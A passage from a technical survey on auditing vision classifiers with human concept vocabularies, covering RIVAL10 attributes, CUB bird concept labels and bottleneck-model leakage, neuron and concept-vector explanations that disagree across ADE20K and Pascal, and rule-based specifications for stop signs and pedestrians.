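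In the same study, Moayeri and colleagues greyed out one attribute at a time, such as the wheels of a car. For most combinations of model and attribute, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and the largest average drop was about 3.5%. They suggest that the attributes people find informative are not very important to these classifiers. This may go too far, because a car without visible wheels still has a windscreen and doors, and a network could use wheels when they are visible and other parts when they aren't. The test also left out attributes that cover the whole object, such as "metallic". Still, the results give little reason to think that these 18 attributes describe what the networks respond to.

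Some of Con_spec's creators have since used a wider vocabulary. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) again used RIVAL10's photographs and CLIP's text vectors, but their concepts included places and surroundings. Instead of comparing concept strengths, they tested concepts more directly by erasing them from the activations. They looked for the smallest set of concepts that preserved the network's answer when all the others on the list were erased. For some correctly classified ships, "harbour" was enough on its own, and for some deer, "forest" was. For the same images, they also looked for the smallest set whose removal changed the answer, which for some ships was "bay" together with "countryside".

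This improves coverage because an auditor can see a dependence on the background that the 18 attributes did not reveal. Erasing a concept also tests whether the output depends on it, which no strength predicate does. Canizales and colleagues also adjust for the fact that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate parts of its space by subtracting the average from each. But "harbour" is still a direction that CLIP derives from a word. If CLIP gives almost any picture of a ship a high score for "harbour", keeping that direction also keeps some information about the ship, and the network's answer may stay the same for that reason.

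## CUB birds: a field-guide vocabulary labelled by crowd workers

Computer scientists had to think up the attributes for RIVAL10, but CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, uses the existing vocabulary of birdwatchers. They tell species apart by features such as the shape of the bill, the colour of the breast or the pattern on the wing. CUB has become the standard test for concept bottleneck models (CBMs) on photographs. Crowd workers, rather than birdwatchers, recorded which features each photograph shows.

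### Where the 312 attributes came from

In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues describe collecting 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They searched Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and showed each result to several Mechanical Turk workers to filter out unsuitable pictures. They took the species names from an online field guide and based the attributes on whatbird.com, a separate website that helps people identify a bird from its features. The attributes form 28 groups, such as belly colour, and each option in a group is a yes-or-no attribute. Belly colour has 15 options, and all the groups together have 312.

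The vocabulary therefore comes from people who identify birds, which gives CUB a better starting point than most datasets. It still cannot separate every species. Wah and colleagues note that even expert birdwatchers can hardly tell some sparrows apart by eye.

The labels have a weaker basis than the field-guide vocabulary. Koh and colleagues report that each label came from a single crowd worker with no expertise in birds. The worker also rated their certainty from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definitely). For the locations of the bird's parts, five workers marked each photograph and the dataset uses the median of their clicks, so CUB's part locations are more reliable than its labels for attributes such as colour.

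### How a photograph without legs gets a leg colour

Koh and colleagues found the attribute labels noisy when they prepared CUB for their bottleneck models. For the same species, some workers chose "red" for the belly and others chose "rufous", a reddish brown. The researchers therefore took a majority vote within each species. If workers had marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph got the label "black wings".

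Majority voting can give a photograph a leg-colour label even when the legs are hidden. Suppose workers marked black legs in 40 of 60 photographs of a crow, and long grass hides the legs in ten of the others. Because 40 is a majority, all 60 photographs get the label "black legs", including those ten. During training, a CBM is penalised whenever it fails to predict black legs for one of the ten. It can avoid the penalty only by using something else in the picture, such as the bill, that identifies the bird as a crow.

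The vote can also remove the label for a visible feature. Male red-winged blackbirds are black, while the females are streaky brown. If most photographs of the species show males, a photograph of a female gets the label "black" and loses the label "brown".

Koh and colleagues acknowledge these exceptions, which they attribute to hidden parts and to differences of sex and age, but they judged the approximation mostly true. A less drastic option was to use the file, listed in the README of *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, that gives the percentage of the time people thought each attribute was present in each species. These percentages keep differences that a vote removes by giving 51% and 99% the same label.

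After the vote, Koh and colleagues kept only the 112 attributes present in at least 10 species. This is sensible for training, because a network needs examples, but it removed some of the most useful marks for identifying a bird. An attribute that only four species share, for example, narrows 200 candidates to four. Most later work on CBMs uses these 112 concepts and the species-level labels.

The labels also affect experiments in which a person corrects the model. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections by copying in the species-level label, but only for concepts visible in the photograph. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a system that selects which concept a person should label. In one example, it requests the wing shape of a bird with closed wings and the under-tail colour of a bird whose tail is in shadow. These are good questions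 for someone watching the live bird, but someone with only the photograph could not answer them. The simulated person always can, because the answers come from the species-level labels.

### How often the two sets of labels agree

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species-level labels with the workers' original labels for each image. The two agree on about 82% of all pairs of image and concept, so they conflict on about 20 of the 112 concepts for an average photograph. In roughly 13 of these, the worker marked the concept as present and the species-level label says it is absent. In the other seven, the species-level label says the concept is present and the worker did not mark it, as with the crow's legs. Agreement rises to just 84% when only the labels that workers marked "definitely", about 55% of the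 total, are counted.

Saralajew and colleagues treat 82% as the score a model would get against the species-level labels if its predictions matched exactly what each image shows. Published models score far higher, with those of Koh and colleagues matching about 97% of the labels. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score this high only by predicting features that are typical of the species but not visible in the image.

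That conclusion is a little too strong, because it treats the worker's label as the truth about the image. If one worker chose "rufous" where most chose "red", that worker's labels conflict with the majority's on both colors, and the majority may well be right about both, even if the worker was certain. A model that looked carefully at every bird could therefore agree with the species-level labels more than 82% of the time.

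In the same audit, Saralajew and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the species-level labels, and both matched about 95% of them. The same models matched about 81% of the workers' labels for individual images, compared with 82% for the species-level labels themselves. So where the models' predictions differed from the species-level labels, they were no closer to what the workers had seen in the photographs.

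### How far the concepts alone can go

If a CBM really identifies birds from its 112 concepts, its accuracy should depend on how much those concepts reveal about the species. To measure this without images, Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to predict the species from the workers' labels for each photograph. The best, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5%, so the concepts are informative, but widely used concept models have reported accuracies of 70% or more.

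The species-level labels would be useless for this test. Every species has its own pattern of 112 labels, so a classifier could identify the species without error by looking up the pattern in a table. A network that recognises the species by any means can use the same table to fill in all 112 concepts correctly without examining any of them.

Saralajew and colleagues call 37.5% the centre of a reference band, not a ceiling. The workers made mistakes, and a network that identifies a bird's features more accurately could score higher. A yes-or-no label also drops detail that a concept score can legitimately express, such as the exact shade of a breast or the length of a bill. An accuracy of 45% would therefore prove little. The gap between 37.5% and over 70% is large enough to need an explanation, and the rest of the audit is a search for one.

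### Where the extra accuracy comes from

A model can bypass its concept scores. Concept embedding models (CEMs) are a popular variant of CBMs in which each concept has a short vector of numbers as well as the score that a user sees. Saralajew and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the visible scores alone. With image-level labels, the CEM was right 67.5% of the time and the classifier 52.2%. A classifier that received the hidden vectors reached 68.6%, so the information missing from the scores was in the vectors. For an ordinary CBM, the gap between the model and the scores-only classifier was only one percentage point.

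The visible scores can also contain species information, which is the leakage described earlier. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* distinguishes extra information about the class from extra information about other concepts. Researchers often try to prevent leakage by rounding each score to yes or no, which removes any information in the decimals. For the CEM trained on species-level labels, rounding lowered the linear classifier's accuracy only from 69.7% to 69.5%, because the yes-or-no pattern alone identifies the species.

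To find out how this information gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues changed one part of the network at a time. The most important factor was how much of the image each score could depend on. In an ordinary network such as ResNet50, a score for "red bill" can depend on almost the whole image. BagNet computes its features from small square patches, and a concept's score is its best match in any patch. The next table shows results for networks trained only to predict the species-level concept labels. The last column is the accuracy of a linear classifier whose only input is the concept scores.

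| Network | Patch size in pixels (image: 224 × 224) | Concept labels matched | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The fall from 72% to 43% suggests that much of the species information in the scores came from outside any one small patch. Some of that information is legitimate, since a 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of the picture and will miss some real features, such as the shape of a wing. Concept accuracy also fell, and the researchers point out that the two networks may differ in more than patch size. They present the experiment as evidence of a mechanism, not as an exact breakdown of the accuracy.

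Training BagNet-33 on concepts and species together raised the accuracy of predicting species from its concept scores from 43% to 55%. However, the share of concept labels that the scores matched fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

A less obvious route is the length of the network's internal vector. A standard concept score is

$$s_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

where $g$ is the vector for the image, $w_i$ is the vector for concept $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. Only the angle expresses how well the image fits the concept. A longer $g$ strengthens every positive score at once, whatever the concept. In the standard CBM that Saralajew and colleagues examined, the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the scores. When the researchers fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy hardly changed (82.8% to 81.6%), but species accuracy dropped from 39.8%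 to 3.4%.

### Heads in place of wings

With BagNet-33, species accuracy fell to near the reference band, which might suggest that the model's scores now measure the concepts they are named after. This is easy to check because each score comes from one patch whose position is known. Saralajew and colleagues measured how often that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the point workers had marked for the relevant bird part. They counted only cases in which the part was visible and the model had correctly predicted the concept.

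| Part named by the concept | Trained on species-level labels | Trained on image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the network mostly used the head to judge the body, wings and tail, as the example of the crow in the grass would suggest. All photographs of a species have the same labels, so the patch that best identifies the species also predicts every concept well, and for birds that patch is usually on the head. For legs and tails, the network's patch was near the right place less often than a randomly chosen point, which would be near it at most about 7% of the time. The test is harder for these parts because they are small and lie towards the edge of the picture.

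With the same network architecture, image-level labels helped with the body and wings. The improvement was smaller on a stricter test. For two concepts that share a description, such as a brown wing and a brown breast, the researchers checked whether the patch was closer to the named part than to the other. The patch was closer to the named part in 56.9% of cases with image-level labels and 51.9% with species-level labels, compared with 50% by chance.

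*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of checking concept scores against CUB's part locations. In its opening example, a CBM gives a bird an 86.4% probability of having a grey forehead. A heatmap of the pixels behind this score highlights the bird's underside, and the probability is still 82.7% when the whole head is removed from the picture. Huang and colleagues blamed a step that averages features over the whole image, and they designed a model without it. A change of architecture may not be enough, because in the later audit BagNet-33, which scores each concept from a single patch, still chose the wrong patch with species-level labels.

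### Hiding the part

A concept's score in an ordinary network can't be traced to a single patch, so Saralajew and colleagues tested these networks by blurring the part that a concept refers to and recording how far the concept's score fell. They also blurred random areas of the same image, because any damage to an image can change a network's output.

In the CEM, whose concept scores run from 0 to 1, blurring the body part a concept describes lowered its score by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area. Yet blurring the described part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user who checked the concept scores to find out why would have seen almost no difference.

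Hiding the part a concept describes did lower BagNet-33's scores, by an average of 0.437, which is 0.355 more than hiding a random area did. These scores run from −1 to 1, so the drops are not comparable with the CEM's. Most of the effect came from the head, so the average alone would make the model look sounder than it is. Hiding the head lowered the scores for its concepts by 0.755, while hiding other parts lowered theirs by 0.135.

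Species-level labels aren't the only cause of the problem. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model (2025)* examines "label-free" CBMs, which need no concept labels from people. The heatmaps it shows for these models on CUB mostly highlight irrelevant regions or several parts at once.

In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) used CUB's image-level labels for all 312 attributes and trained the same network with and without part locations. A concept scored a hit if a window around the peak of its heatmap contained the right part. The window covers about 16% of the image, so the test is generous.

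| | Without part locations | With part locations |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 86.2% | 85.9% |
| Concept prediction (mean average precision) | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| Heatmap peaks near the right part | 17.8% | 98.4% |

Mean average precision is 100 when every image with a concept ranks above every image without it. The two models are practically the same on this measure and on species accuracy. But the peak is nearly always near the right part in one model, and only about as often as chance in the other. These figures come from single runs, but a difference of 80 points is far too large to be noise. An auditor who only compares concept scores with concept labels could not tell the two models apart, and would have no grounds for reporting that either one measures the colour of a wing.

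Using part locations also requires fairly few annotated images. When Yan and colleagues kept the concept labels and part locations for only about 200 of CUB's 3,994 training images, the hit rate was still about 85%. A score for wing colour can still be wrong even when it is based on the wing, because the network could recognise the species from its wing and then predict the colour typical of that species. To rule this out, an auditor would need photographs in which the wing is an unusual colour for the species, or images edited to change only the wing's colour.

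### When extra information is legitimate

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, which defends some leakage when the vocabulary is incomplete, also defines which leakage counts as "benign". The internal representation of each concept $i$ must split into a component $\bar{C}_i$, which changes when a user corrects the concept, and a remainder $R_i$. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

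$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

$Y$ is the species, $X$ the image, $C$ the true concept labels, $R$ all the remainders together, and $\hat{C}_{-i}$ the representations of the other concepts. $I(A; B \mid D)$ measures how much information $B$ adds about $A$ when $D$ is already known. The first condition means that the remainders hold whatever the image reveals about the species beyond the listed concepts. The second means that the component a user can correct adds as much information about the species as the concept itself does.

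The evidence comes from a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. A model with no room for leakage identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A second model had 500 extra internal values with no assigned meaning, and its training heavily penalized misidentifying the species when every listed concept was set to its true value. It reached 73.3%, predicted the concepts almost as well as the first model, and still improved when a simulated user corrected them. For a typical species, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most influential internal values. Two training runs of the first model shared 4.5. Without the penalty, the second model shared only 2.0 with the first.

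This is a good argument for letting a model use more than its vocabulary, and Saralajew and colleagues accept it. They describe CUB's list of concepts as incomplete and do not want to remove every source of extra accuracy, but they ask researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

The definition of benign leakage does not answer that question, because it compares the model with the concept labels. Under majority voting, every crow has the label "black legs". A score that depends on the crow's head matches this label as well as one that depends on its legs, so both could meet the conditions. Where a model stores its extra information matters more to an auditor. The model with 500 additional values adds up weighted contributions to reach its answer, so an auditor can calculate how much came from the 22 named concepts and how much from the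 unnamed values. If the information about the species is inside the score for "black legs", the auditor cannot make that calculation.

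## ADE20K and Pascal: one model explained with two labelled datasets

CUB has two sets of labels for the same photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues instead explained one trained network twice, each time with a different labelled dataset, so that differences between the explanations could not come from the network.

The network was a ResNet18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. The two datasets were ADE20K, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. In both, people have labelled the objects in each image and many of the objects' parts. Researchers call these probe datasets because they use them to examine networks trained on other images.

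The simplest explanation was a linear model that predicts the network's output from the concept labels. For "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "cornfield", they were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20K, and tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal. An auditor who had only the Pascal results might report that the network uses dogs as evidence of a cornfield.

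### Seven neurons called "pool table"

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, names individual neurons. In this kind of network, a neuron produces a coarse map of where in the image it is active. As Lee and colleagues describe the method, the auditor keeps the strongly active regions, scales the map up and compares it with the regions labelled with each concept. The measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

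$$\text{IoU}(C) = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L_C(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L_C(x)|}$$

Here $M(x)$ is the active region in image $x$, and $L_C(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $C$. The neuron gets the name of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above a threshold, usually 0.04.

123 neurons passed the threshold with both datasets. The paper's main text reports that 60 of them received very different names, while its appendix lists 69. Which names count as very different is partly a matter of judgement, since the list includes "car" and "bus" but not "computer" and "TV monitor". Other cases are beyond argument, such as the seven neurons that were all called "pool table" under ADE20K but had seven different names under Pascal.

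| Neuron | IoU with "pool table" (ADE20K) | Name under Pascal | IoU with that name (Pascal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 0.135 | airplane | 0.079 |
| 198 | 0.064 | ceiling | 0.066 |
| 239 | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 289 | 0.049 | food | 0.059 |
| 360 | 0.048 | bird | 0.041 |
| 413 | 0.090 | motorbike | 0.070 |
| 446 | 0.193 | TV monitor | 0.086 |

The seven probably do not all detect pool tables. The name may be the best available match for some shape or texture that ADE20K has no word for. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used ADE20K to examine a network that classifies CUB's birds. "Pool table" was again among the best-matching concepts for the network's strongest activations, with an IoU of 0.328. Classifying birds does not require detecting pool tables, so even a high IoU does not make a name sensible.

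Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so both names could be right. To check this, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed each neuron's IoU for the name from the other dataset. Only seven of the 69 neurons scored above 0.04 for both names, so the researchers concluded that such neurons do not explain the disagreement.

This check can miss matches because the datasets use different words for the same thing. ADE20K labels aircraft and buses "plane" and "autobus". Thirteen of the 69 neurons are called "airplane" or "bus" under Pascal, and all thirteen have an IoU of exactly 0 with that name on ADE20K, presumably because no ADE20K image has that label. Neuron 47 is one of them. Its highest-scoring name on ADE20K has an IoU of 0.135, so its IoU with "plane" could be as high as that without the check showing it.

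IoU also depends on how common a concept is in the dataset. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 equal-sized patches across a dataset, and horses cover only 20 patches. Even if the neuron is active on all 20, its IoU with "horse" is 20/1,000, or 0.02, which is below the threshold. In a dataset with 300 horse patches, the same neuron could score 0.3. So a low IoU on one dataset is poor evidence that the neuron does not respond to horses.

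### The same 32 words, different directions

For the third method, TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one CAV per dataset for each of 32 fairly common concepts. This comparison is the most informative of the three because both datasets use the same words for the concepts. They measured the similarity between each concept's two CAVs as the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

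The average cosine similarity was about 0.09 according to the paper's table, or 0.078 according to its text. The most similar pair was "ceiling", at 0.267, and the similarity for "rock" was very slightly negative. Two random directions in 512 dimensions, the size of these vectors, typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the two "chair" vectors, at 0.034, were no more similar than random ones.

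A shortage of chair images can't be the reason. Chairs appear in 16.7% of ADE20K's images and 13.5% of Pascal's, or roughly 2,000 and 800 training examples respectively. Each vector also worked well on its own dataset, with an AUROC of about 0.9.

For comparison, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used a single collection of images and found a cosine of 0.44 between their CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", although their network and layer were different. The vectors for these two bathroom objects were much more similar than the vectors for the same object in two datasets.

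The same study found a reliance on surroundings, which is part of the explanation. Its vector for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and its vector for "building" often responded to an upper corner of the image, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor photograph. If chairs appear around dining tables in one dataset and under cats in the other, a classifier can learn different clues for finding them in each.

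Both vectors may still be useful for detecting chairs despite their low similarity, because many directions can separate the same two groups of images. Trying the ADE20K vector on Pascal's chairs would be a fairer test of detection. TCAV, though, depends on the direction itself, and steps along two nearly perpendicular vectors can easily have opposite effects on a class score. An auditor could find that chairs raise the "conference room" score with one dataset and lower it with the other.

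### Could it just be noise?

Names and vectors also vary when an auditor draws a new sample from the same dataset, so some of the disagreement between the ADE20K and Pascal results might come from sampling. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) measured this variation for Network Dissection in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They resampled one probe dataset 100 times and recorded how often each neuron received its most frequent name.

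| Network | Average share of runs giving the most frequent name |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% |
| ResNet50 | 79.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% |

ResNet50 is the network most similar to the ResNet18 that Ramaswamy and colleagues explained. If ResNet18 behaves like ResNet50, noise accounts for some of the changed names, but probably not for half of them. For ConvNeXt, the names would be unreliable even if the dataset stayed the same.

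Yan, Oikarinen and Weng also describe a way to give each neuron a set of possible names that includes the right one with a guaranteed probability. The guarantee assumes that the right name is on the list of concepts and that the images are a random sample from the population of interest. Moving from ADE20K to Pascal can break both assumptions.

More data has a similar limit for CAVs. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* proves that, under mild conditions, the variance due to the choice of random comparison images falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of those images. The vector converges to a fixed direction, but that direction depends on the concept images and on the population that supplies the random ones. Two auditors who draw random images from different populations could therefore get different vectors, however many images they use. The TCAV score may keep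 varying even as $N$ grows, because it has a hard cut-off at zero, although averaging over several runs reduces the variation.

A better measure of overlap would not solve the problem either. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures by randomly deleting half of a concept's labels, or by adding as many false labels as there were true ones. Either change should lower the score a good measure gives. IoU passed both tests, so it is a reasonable choice for Network Dissection. The version of AUROC that measures how well an activation predicts a concept label failed the first test, because it dropped noticeably for only about 53% of neurons. The high AUROCs of the 32 CAVs would therefore be weak evidence of how completely each dataset labels its chairs.

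### What an expert's list would fix

ADE20K and Pascal have different vocabularies, and the same word covers different images in each. These differences are separate causes of disagreement between the explanations, and an expert-written list of concepts would help only with the difference in vocabulary.

Someone who knew the subject could merge "plane" with "airplane", remove words that do not matter for scenes and add missing ones. La Rosa and Gilpin show that this can work. One neuron in a scene classifier was named "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093, but the images suggested it responded to shop windows, for which ADE20K has no label. They added the missing concepts, used a segmentation model to mark them in the images, and got a more fitting name with a higher IoU. The user could only suggest words, and the neuron would have kept its old name if the new word had matched its activations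 less well.

The CAV experiment shows differences between the datasets that a better list of words would not remove. Its 32 words were already the same in both datasets, and a word like "chair" doesn't need an expert to define it. But an image labelled "bedroom" in Pascal tends to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, whereas ADE20K shows whole bedrooms. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's.

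Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran a test without any concept words. They kept the network's internal features, retrained only its last layer on each probe dataset, and checked how often the new layer reproduced the original network's predictions. It did so for 75.7% of images with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. They treat these figures as upper limits on how much of the network any explanation from that dataset could capture. That interpretation is too strong, because a few thousand images spread over 365 classes is not much data for training a layer. But the concept vocabulary cannot explain the shortfall, since the test did not use one.

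The explanations also depend on who or what outlines the concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin kept ADE20K's images and word list but replaced the human outlines with ones from a segmentation model. For the strongest activations, only 56% of the concepts in the explanations stayed the same. Some changes were trivial, such as "CD player" becoming "video player", but others were errors, such as tanks labelled as arcade machines. Average IoU was about the same with either set of outlines, so an auditor could not have used it to decide which names to believe.

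An expert could do more by choosing the images. For "chair", the expert could ask for images of chairs in churches, gardens and empty rooms, and of similar places without chairs, so that the surroundings are no longer a useful clue. Outlines also help. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained CAVs to match the object's outline, those CAVs relied less on the background than ordinary ones did.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. This helps describe how the network behaves on familiar images, but it can make it harder to tell whether the network relies on the chair or the dining room, because a similar dataset will usually show chairs in dining rooms, as the training data does.

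### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

An explanation such as "bathroom, because of the toilet and the shower" suggests that the network first detects the toilet and the shower and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubted this and tested how easily a model can learn the concepts. They trained a linear classifier for each concept on the features of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They compared the average precision for the concepts with that for the classes, adjusting the scores as if every concept and class were equally common.

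| Labels | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden (which includes ADE20K and Pascal) and Places365 | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB | 2.3% | 65.9% |

For ten randomly chosen scenes, they also looked at the five concepts that another method ranked most important. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower, from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%.

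The low medians make the concept detectors look worse than they are. The adjustment treats a CUB concept as if it appeared in one image in 200. At that rate, a detector that finds 80% of the true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other images has a precision of about 4%, although many people would call it decent. The comparison also favours the classes, because a whole network was trained on them, while the concepts got one linear layer on top of features learned for another task.

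The result shows that an auditor who trains simple concept classifiers on these datasets will often get scores that are less reliable than the class predictions they are supposed to explain. The network may still be able to detect a shower.

Ramaswamy and colleagues propose using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes. Applied strictly, this rule would remove small or subtle features that may be exactly what an expert cares about, such as the microaneurysms in retinal photographs. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, keep such concepts but give them less weight. In a simplified setting, their method estimates the importance of concept $k$ as approximately

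$$v_k = \frac{u_k \cdot w}{u_k \cdot u_k + \lambda \sigma_k^2}$$

where $w$ is the direction that determines the output, $u_k$ is the average direction found for the concept, $\sigma_k$ is the uncertainty about that direction and $\lambda$ is a constant. The more uncertain the direction, the closer the importance gets to zero. Without the correction, long lists are risky. If only one concept matters and the rest are noise, the chance that an ordinary linear fit ranks the right one first falls exponentially as the list grows. A low score from the corrected method still needs careful reading, since it can mean that the concept is unimportant or that the auditor could not measure it.

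### How many concepts can people use?

Long lists are also hard for readers to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk, most of whom knew little about machine learning, and showed them photographs with explanations for four possible scenes. Participants ticked the concepts they saw, and the page added up each scene's score. They then guessed which scene the network had predicted. One group saw ten example photographs per scene instead of concepts.

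| Explanation | Participants | Median time per image | Concepts present that people ticked | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 25 | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

The researchers chose only images for which ticking the correct concepts would give the network's answer the highest score, so people's errors came from how they used the concepts. The concepts helped only slightly more than the example photographs and took longer to use.

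In a second task, participants saw how a longer list explains more of the network's predictions and chose the length they preferred. Of these participants, 82% chose lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The paper's upper limit of 32 rests mainly on these preferences, because nobody tried the recognition task with 64 concepts and the share of correct guesses barely changed between 8 and 32. The longer lists also included obscure items such as "ashcan" and "pedestal", which may have lowered recognition as much as the length did. The researchers expect that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

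Even as a rough guide, the limit affects how auditors can use the datasets described so far. A person can check a photograph for all 18 of RIVAL10's attributes, but not for all 112 of CUB's concepts, which are far too many. A program can test any number of concepts, but a person judging whether a violation matters needs a short list, and whoever picks that list is again choosing a vocabulary.

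## Traffic signs and pedestrians: properties written from definitions and requirements

Engineers who build safety-critical systems usually write down what a system must do before they collect data to build and test it. The RIVAL10 study started from the data instead, so requirements like ears > tail reflect photographers' habits. Writing the property first avoids this problem, and it works best for things with a clear definition, such as stop signs.

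### Rules for a stop sign

Traffic regulations fix a stop sign's shape, colour and wording. Dankworth and colleagues used it as their main example in a short position paper of October 2025, which contains two kinds of rule. A sufficient condition is enough to make something a stop sign:

$$\text{red} \wedge \text{octagonal} \Rightarrow \text{stop sign}$$

A necessary condition is one that no stop sign can lack:

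$$\neg\text{octagonal} \Rightarrow \neg\text{stop sign}$$

Writing these rules requires no photographs, and anyone can check them against the regulations. The properties are therefore about as valid as properties can be, but only where the regulations apply. Japan's stop sign, for example, is a red triangle pointing down, so a classifier that satisfied the second rule would miss every stop sign there.

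Small differences in wording also matter. In the longer version of their paper, Dankworth and colleagues test this rule:

$$\text{stop sign} \Leftrightarrow \text{octagonal} \wedge \text{red} \wedge \text{stop symbol}$$

The double arrow makes the three concepts together necessary and sufficient, so the network must not classify a sign as a stop sign if snow covers the word "STOP". The shorter rule requires the network to classify it as one, as a driver would from its shape.

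The list has eight such rules for German traffic signs. One wrongly equates "no entry" with a white circle with a red border. A 50 km/h sign also fits that description, so this rule makes it a no-entry sign, while another makes it a speed limit. No classifier that gives one answer per image can satisfy both rules. The no-entry rule was presumably meant for the empty white disc that closes a German road to all vehicles, and it should have required the disc to be empty.

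Their rules for handwritten digits conflict in a similar way. One rule requires every eight to have a crossing, and another allows crossings only in fours and sevens, so every eight breaks at least one. Some of these rules may be alternatives for different handwriting, but then an "or" should join them. These mistakes are easy to make, but a careful reader can find them in the list without running a network, which is an advantage over the 522 predicates derived from RIVAL10.

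### Nobody can define a pedestrian

A car also has to recognise pedestrians, and no regulation fixes what they look like. This conflicts with the assumption in ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in cars, that engineers can specify each component completely. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reviewed the methods the standard recommends and estimated that about half of those for verification and testing become unusable without a specification, even if people can understand how the component works.

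Salay and Czarnecki propose writing the strongest partial specification possible and adding requirements for the dataset. Their sufficient condition for a pedestrian is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing. This is not a necessary condition, because someone in a wheelchair does not meet it. Their necessary condition is a height of less than eight feet, which most dogs and bins also meet. A mannequin meets even the sufficient condition, so they suggest adding context, such as a rule that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window.

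They also identify a "grounding problem". The condition describes "pedestrian" in terms of "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head", but nobody can define those over pixels either. The stop sign has a milder form of this problem. An octagon has an exact geometric definition, but a photograph of a sign seen at an angle and half hidden by a branch contains no exact octagon. To check either rule on an image, an auditor needs a way to detect the concepts, which in practice means a model trained on labelled examples.

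Engineers can sometimes avoid specifying "pedestrian" by specifying "obstacle", which is easier. A car that brakes for every obstacle also brakes for every pedestrian. As Salay and Czarnecki point out, this no longer works if the car must choose which of two obstacles to hit. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, instead measure how much an image can change before people's performance suffers, and require the network to withstand changes within that range. This requirement needs no definition of a pedestrian, but it covers only robustness to changes in the image.

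Rahimi (2019), in *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, called on requirements engineers to specify concepts such as "pedestrian" explicitly. Dictionaries don't help much with this. For example, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes the definition of a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which excludes anyone in a wheelchair. Rahimi and others therefore tried to build a description from what people write. In *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian*, Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021) searched books, dictionaries and other sources for words associated with "pedestrian" and found 1,207 distinct terms, which they filtered by similarity.

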